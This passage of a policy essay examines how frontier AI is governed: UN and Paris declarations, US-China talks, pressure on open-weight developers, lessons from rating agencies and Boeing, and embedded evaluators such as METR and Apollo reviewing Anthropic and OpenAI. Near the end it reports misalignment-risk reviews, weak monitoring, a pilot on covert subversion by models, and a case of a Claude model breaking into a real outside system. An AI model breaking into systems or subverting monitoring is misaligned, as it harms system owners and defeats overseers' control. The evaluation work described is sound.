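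This case gives little support to company leadership. Companies moved first with the technology, but they haven't produced rules that other companies follow. If a government hired one of them to cool the planet, the company's financial troubles could also affect everyone. If it ran out of money and suddenly stopped after years of large-scale spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly.

### Where international AI governance stands

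Governments have gone further on AI, though mostly by issuing statements. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue where governments meet companies and researchers. Neither can make binding rules. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In July the panel presented a preliminary report at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva, warning that safeguards were not keeping up with the technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

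Smaller groups have made more specific proposals. On September 21, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for mandatory testing before a model's release, with enough access for independent evaluators. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, help verify compliance and call governments together when models crossed certain thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but the United States, China, Britain and France weren't on the original list.

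France hosted its own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9. Its first signatories were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to work on a common way to evaluate frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down models they still control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. The declaration doesn't set a shared limit on risk.

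The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. Google and Meta had both signed Trump's accord in September, so they accept some voluntary promises. Meta's absence is less surprising, since it had also refused the European code of practice.

On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

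The summit's participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They didn't make access depend on following safety rules, but a framework that did could give poorer countries a practical reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund did.

### The United States and China

Any limit on frontier AI will have little effect unless the United States and China accept it, because most leading developers are in those two countries. Their governments first met officially on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. As of early December 2026, the two countries had no binding agreement on frontier AI.

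The United States and China seem more likely to agree on preventing misuse than on limiting the pace of development. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a contagious pathogen, both countries would suffer, whichever one built the model. Each therefore has a selfish reason to want good safeguards in the other's models. A limit on development would require both to give up a possible lead, and neither can easily check what the other is training. Both treat leadership in AI as a national security priority, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026).

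### Five ways to put pressure on outsiders

Countries can spread a rule by making compliance a condition of access to their markets, as they did with oil tankers. Crews used to fill empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and then pump the oily water into the sea. In 1978 governments agreed to a treaty requiring large new tankers to carry this water in separate tanks. Port inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the separate tanks and could turn away ships without them, even those from countries outside the treaty. Owners who wanted to deliver oil to the main importing countries had to comply.

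The European Union's AI Act puts similar pressure on foreign developers by covering those that offer their models in Europe. But developers can decide that a market isn't worth the trouble. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

Countries can give outsiders a reason to join by agreeing to accept each other's test results. Since 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed common methods. A company can test a chemical once rather than repeating the test in each country. Brazil, India and South Africa later joined the system without being OECD members, so that other countries would accept their laboratories' results.

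AI has no similar system, but the Paris Call's plan for comparable test results could be the start of one. Governments may find this fairly easy to agree on. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Barrett, 2016) found that governments coordinate their actions relatively easily, even though they struggle to make voluntary sacrifices or punish those that don't. But developers might all choose the country with the most lenient testers, much as they might choose the most lenient of several competing private regulators.

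Governments can control scarce inputs such as chips without the consent of the countries or firms that refuse to join. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got some through, according to *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026). The US government also approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip. *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* (The News) reports that a congressional commission concluded that Chinese labs work close to the frontier despite having much less computing power.

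These controls may explain part of the seven-month gap, though nobody knows how much. The delay is useful because the time horizon that METR measures would grow almost fourfold in seven months at its current pace. But the controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, so using them now may weaken them later. The United States would also have more trouble using chips to enforce a safety agreement if China saw the controls as a way to keep it behind.

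Governments can also influence firms through what they buy. Several US departments ban Chinese models such as DeepSeek, although private companies can still use them, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. The House chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. This would affect many companies that sell to the government, but not firms without government customers.

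Private buyers can do the same by passing a standard down their supply chains. A bank could refuse software built on an untested model, and its suppliers would have to ask their own suppliers which models they use. The standard can then reach a developer in a country whose government rejects it. But this works only if buyers care more about the standard than the price.

### Why open-weight models are harder to reach

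The House chairmen's investigation shows that a developer may depend little on the people who use its open-weight models. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One version helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none.

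A regulator therefore can't find this use by following payments or discourage it by threatening sales, because nothing is sold. The table shows what each kind of pressure can still do.

| Pressure | What it can still do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Penalize companies that host or use an untested model | Take revenue from a developer that gives the model away |
| Mutual recognition | Let several countries test exactly the same file | Stop users from removing safeguards after the test |
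| Chip controls | Slow the training of the next model | Recall existing copies |
| Government purchasing | Keep a model out of contractors' work | Reach companies with no public contracts |
| Supply-chain standards | Make suppliers list the models in their products | Reach someone who uses a copy privately |

These pressures work best on established companies, which have customers and lawyers, but they give a terrorist with a downloaded model no reason to comply. DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, so a sudden ban would be expensive, but the company could comply.

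The chairmen were mainly worried about dependence on China. They compared the models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone companies kept buying after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost billions of dollars. The chairmen have a political interest in emphasizing the threat from China, and the title of the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) makes a strong claim about motive. But the details about Airbnb and DoorDash came from the companies themselves. The committees also accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

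Their main solution is to build competitive American open-weight models. This could reduce dependence on China, but it would do little about dangerous misuse, because an attacker could download an American model just as easily. Tests of any open-weight model should therefore measure what it can do after someone has removed its safeguards. The Paris Call acknowledged the danger of removing safeguards but set no rule about it.

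China's government has far more power than any foreign regulator to stop a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model, and it already makes companies register many public AI services. The registration checks deal largely with political content, but officials could add tests for biological and cyber risks. Foreign governments would have to persuade them, so US-China talks matter more for open-weight models than any of the five pressures.

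### Would other countries accept American rules?

Companies and officials in the United States are likely to write many of the first detailed rules for frontier AI, perhaps through a body like Google's proposed FARO. Critics say other countries would have little reason to respect those rules. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models without consulting other governments. A country whose researchers lost access might reasonably fear that the United States could use safety tests as a trade weapon.

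One reply is that countries often adopt rules they didn't write if the rules are useful. In 1990, drug regulators and industry groups from Europe, Japan and the United States started writing common requirements for testing medicines. China's regulator joined them in 2017, which made it easier for Chinese drug companies to sell abroad. This encourages supporters of joint rule-writing, since private companies helped design the system from the start. Chinese AI companies that want foreign business customers could have a similar reason to accept foreign tests, though those that mainly give away their models would have less reason to do so.

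Another reply is that powerful countries can sometimes get others to adopt rules without winning them over. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards. The task force publishes a list of those with weak controls, which makes banks and investors wary of them. In 2021 economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that being listed reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. But this kind of pressure can produce laws that officials barely enforce, and China is far harder to isolate than most of the countries on the list.

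Giving outsiders a say from the start seems better for rules that require sacrifices. Countries will probably accept an American format for reporting test results if it saves them work, but they have much less reason to let Americans decide when they must stop training a model. They could also join China's new AI organization in Shanghai instead. Besides the reserved seats that the Council on Foreign Relations' experts proposed, an American rule-writing body could publish its reasons for each standard and let other countries run some of the tests. These steps would slow it down, so it might take them only for the most demanding rules.

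### Who joins after the rules are written

A scheme shows that its rules can spread when it attracts members who had no part in writing them. There is a little evidence that the Paris Call has done this. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the day after the meeting, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the original six countries. But these three signed so quickly that they had probably seen the text beforehand, and signing committed them to very little. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) but not in the Dutch version.

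Researchers could follow each scheme for several years and record who joined later, what benefit or pressure persuaded them, and what they then did differently. Google's signature on the Paris Call would be weak evidence of a change in behavior if Google already ran the same tests. If Meta delayed a model because an evaluator it hadn't chosen found a problem, that would be stronger evidence. Perhaps the best evidence would be a Chinese open-weight developer that let foreign evaluators test a model before release and withheld the weights when the model failed, since such a company has very little to lose by refusing.

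## Who holds the rule-makers to account?

Rules that spread across borders affect people who had no part in writing them, and so can private rules within a country. A rule-maker can claim authority over people because they consented, usually by voting or by joining the group that makes the rules, or because it gets them results they couldn't get otherwise. Airline passengers, for example, never vote for air traffic controllers but have good reason to want pilots to obey them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these two grounds input and output legitimacy.

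### Consent and results

Elected governments have the best claim to consent, but only from their own citizens. A farmer in Bangladesh can't vote against an American senator who blocks an AI safety law. Governments do less well on results. Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that Congress tends to pass too few laws against future harms because of its procedures, the incentives of legislators and companies, and the growing complexity of the industries it regulates. Congress sometimes passes landmark laws, for instance after a financial crisis.

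Nobody elects scientists, although taxpayers fund much of their work. Their claim to lead rests on their results, and it is strong on technical questions, such as whether a mirror bacterium could evade the immune system. It is much weaker on how much risk to accept for a new drug, because a biologist's opinion on that counts no more than anyone else's.

A company's safety rules affect bystanders who, unlike its customers and shareholders, never chose to deal with it. The company therefore has to justify writing those rules by showing that they protect people better than public rules would. Outsiders can't judge this if the company keeps most of the evidence secret.

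Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats someone as accountable when outsiders can see what they do, make them justify it and impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as "strong" because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions, takes advice from outside committees and can recall products. Rost rates the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies as the weakest in design of the six arrangements compared. The ratings are one person's judgment, but an official who can recall a product has a power that readers of a company's safety report lack.

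The democratic objection to private rule-making is that good results aren't enough to justify it. In a tradition associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if whoever holds that power is kind. Anthropic carefully explained why it withdrew its pledge to pause, but the people it might put at risk had no way to prevent the withdrawal.

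Defenders of private rules reply that elected governments have the same faults. Regulatory capture, in which a rule-maker serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, can happen in any system, according to *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*. Technology companies already shape AI policy through private lobbying, and a supervised industry body would at least move some of that influence into a formal public process. Governments can also be secretive. Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a commercial program that predicts reoffending, although the court couldn't check how it worked. Lawfare notes that the Trump administration lifted its 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI through informal negotiations, so the public can't easily tell whether partisan or commercial motives played a part.

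Companies can capture the agencies that regulate them. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that nearly a third of the staff in one federal oil royalty program had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. The program was part of the Minerals Management Service, which also regulated safety on offshore rigs. The government did not need the agency's permission to break it up and separate safety regulation from revenue collection, but it did so only after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010.

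### Credit-rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

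The conflict became more dangerous when banks began bundling thousands of home loans into complicated securities. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so an agency loses little by offending one of them. But a few investment banks arranged most mortgage securities, and each could take a lot of business elsewhere. Moody's revenue from rating such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, which was 44 percent of its total revenue that year.

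The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that the three big credit rating agencies were "key enablers of the financial meltdown." Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The commission blamed bad models, pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share and a lack of meaningful public oversight.

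Supervision of the credit rating agencies was weak partly by design. Federal rules had relied on ratings since the 1970s, so many investors had to use them. Yet the SEC got the power to inspect the agencies only in 2007, and the law that gave it this power barred it from regulating their methods.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings and required yearly inspections of the rating agencies. The Senate had also voted 64 to 35 for a board that would choose which agency rated each new mortgage security or similar product, but the final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never adopted the plan. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

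### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checks, because it can't hire enough engineers to inspect every part of every aircraft. From 2009 Boeing chose the members of an in-house unit that acted for the agency. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to this unit. About 45 FAA staff supervised its roughly 1,500 members.

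Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing let the software move part of the tail about four times as far as originally planned, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

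Official inquiries agreed that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS but disagreed about how much to blame delegation. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had made bad assumptions and withheld information, and that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient." It also cited a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the agency, in which 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation and recommended keeping it.

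In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA now approves each member of a company unit that does delegated work, and it must examine the most safety-critical features itself before delegating them. The law also penalizes managers who interfere with the unit and protects employees who report safety problems. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's changes had made retaliation harder, but that it was still possible.

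In Boeing's case, weak supervision seems to have been a larger fault than delegation itself, since flying became much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated a great deal. But delegation can weaken supervision, because an agency that hands over most of its technical work may lose the people who could check it. For the rating agencies, the larger fault was their dependence on the banks they were judging. Closer supervision might have caught some bad ratings, but it would not have ended that dependence.

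### Steele's argument from financial crises

Graham Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary, would give industry bodies only a narrow role. He worries about a system that locks in the advantages of a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

An example from the 2008 crisis fits this argument. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest American investment banks through a program they could leave at any time. By late September 2008 one had failed, two had sold themselves or agreed to, and the other two had become ordinary bank holding companies. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, shut the program down, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work." This is better evidence against voluntary rules than against private rule-writers, because a government agency ran the program.

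The legal scholar Saule Omarova drew a different lesson from the same crisis. Her *Wall Street as Community of Fate* proposes making the financial industry directly responsible for protecting the public from crises, on the theory that firms will watch one another if they expect to suffer together. The nuclear industry's inspections worked a little like this. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), public financial regulators often lost their own struggles before 2008, and governments now face the same difficulties with large technology companies.

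Steele's position still seems the safest of these for AI. Omarova's plan works only if companies believe they share one another's fate, and an AI company that expects to win the race may not believe it.

### What the evaluators want

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. This resembles the FAA's work with Boeing's staff, except that the evaluators don't work for the company. A January 2026 proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that outsiders scrutinize AI less rigorously than they do consumer products, company accounts or food.

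On September 18, 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted every frontier AI company to admit evaluators on at least these terms:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and don't make payment depend on the results.
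2. Each company admits several evaluation groups with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security and privacy.
4. The company can't punish an evaluator for an unflattering result, and the evaluator's funding continues after one.
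5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who assess the same risks.

Several signatories run evaluation groups that could get this work, so they have a stake in the idea. But most of the terms would make it harder for a company to use an evaluator just for appearances. The signatories also described embedded evaluation as an addition to other oversight, not a replacement.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

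On October 20, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

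The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the company.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, but it did neither, and METR changed no conclusions. An evaluator who knows that a company holds a veto may write more cautiously from the start, even if the company never uses it.

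Later work has been done on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto its risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

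In that assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been literally true, but it made the acceleration sound smaller than the company's own estimate.

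In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The table compares three sets of terms.

| Assessment | What evaluators can use | What the company can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
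| Anthropic, misalignment risk (October) | The internal version of the company's risk report | Veto it or redact any part; Anthropic did neither |
| Anthropic, research speed (November) | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews, over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information, though evaluators can say that it did |
| OpenAI, covert subversion by models (pilot agreed in November) | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

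Apollo Research runs the OpenAI pilot and is one of four groups that signed agreements with the company on November 16. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

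Evaluators can help even before they reach a conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company, while collecting transcripts for METR in August, found a set that its own search had missed. These transcripts contained a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system.

### Doubts about independence

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight. Other critics have given specific reasons to doubt that it would.

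In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Similar ties to a client might require an accountant to give up an audit.

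Money can also connect evaluators to companies indirectly. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that pay for evaluation groups, while people move among all three. He applies METR's test for a conflict of interest, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. He compares the arrangement to oil investors paying, through a charity, for the inspection of oil companies.

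The comparison reveals a gap in the evaluators' letter, whose minimum rules on ownership and payment don't mention donors who own shares in AI companies. Signatories would presumably expect an evaluator to disclose such donors. The comparison doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong, and METR's reports contain a good deal that is unflattering to Anthropic.

Accenture is a clearer problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm as one of its evaluators, but in December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group in which about 30,000 Accenture employees would learn to use Claude. That partnership is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

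Some critics worry less about evaluators' independence than about whether their findings have any effect. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* objects that, as far as its author knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, delay or limit a model. The Belfer Center's study of unanswered findings makes this a serious complaint. But the government's order against Fable 5 followed a discovery by Amazon researchers, so an outsider's finding can have consequences when someone with legal power acts on it. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators themselves warn that their work may achieve little if companies ignore it when making decisions.

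### Remedies and their costs

The best evidence on how to make inspectors independent comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories. For some, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool and remeasured some of the pollution to check their work. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories they audited polluted less.

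The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much random assignment contributed by itself. A second team can also repeat a smoke measurement and get roughly the same number, which isn't yet true of a judgment about whether an AI model is misaligned.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies can't pick a lenient auditor | Few groups are qualified, and a biology expert may draw a hacking case |
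| Pooled funding | No single company can cut off the money | The industry still influences the total, and someone must divide it |
| Public majority on the board | Companies can't outvote everyone else | Outsiders depend on staff and companies for information, and the majority may not last |
| Published findings | Others can check the evaluator's reasoning | Details can help attackers and competitors |
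| Whistleblower protection | Employees can reveal what evaluators never see | It helps only if someone competent receives the report and acts |
| Legal liability | Careless evaluators pay for their mistakes | Evaluators may write defensively or refuse the work |

The last cost has already occurred in finance. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies easier to sue over ratings quoted in the sales documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and sales of some securities stalled. Within days the SEC stopped enforcing its requirement that those documents include ratings. Liability for AI evaluators should probably cover dishonesty and gross carelessness but not honest mistakes, at least until there are accepted methods to judge their work against.

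In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies should publish the evidence about risk because the science is too young for anyone to rely on private expert judgment. This is hard to do well because the most useful details are often the most sensitive. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to avoid speeding up other AI developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason. A government laboratory or a second evaluation group could read the full version and report whether the redactions were justified.

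Random assignment and pooled funding most directly address what went wrong at the rating agencies, and Anthropic already supports random assignment. Both need a public body, or at least one the companies don't control, to choose the evaluators and guarantee their access. Whistleblower protection costs less, and lawmakers can adopt it without waiting for better tests. Boeing's history suggests it helps even when a regulator already has formal power.

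### Do evaluators keep their access after bad news?

So far the record is mildly encouraging. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from one Claude model was very low, but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that another part of the company's case wasn't adequately supported. Anthropic gave METR wider access anyway. In July METR also found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents, and in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR.

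But where METR gave a view on the risk at Anthropic, it agreed that the risk was low. A harder test would come if an evaluator found a model too dangerous to release just before a profitable launch. Companies can also reduce an evaluator's access without an open dispute. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other work before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

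Researchers could settle much of this with a public register of evaluations. Evaluators would enter each evaluation, with its terms and questions, before it began, so that readers could see when a check was canceled or a report went unpublished. The register would later show whether the findings were adverse and whether the company invited the evaluator back with at least the same access.

Comparing how often companies renew evaluators after favorable and adverse reports would take time. If companies renewed 90 percent of evaluators after favorable reports and 60 percent after adverse ones, researchers would need about 30 cases of each kind to detect the difference reliably. They would also have to check whether evaluators had softened their findings to keep their access, perhaps by having a second group judge the same evidence. If adverse findings made little difference to renewal and the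 second group usually agreed with the first, companies could reasonably keep choosing their own evaluators. If evaluators regularly lost access after reporting adverse findings, or avoided reporting them, someone else would have to choose the evaluators.
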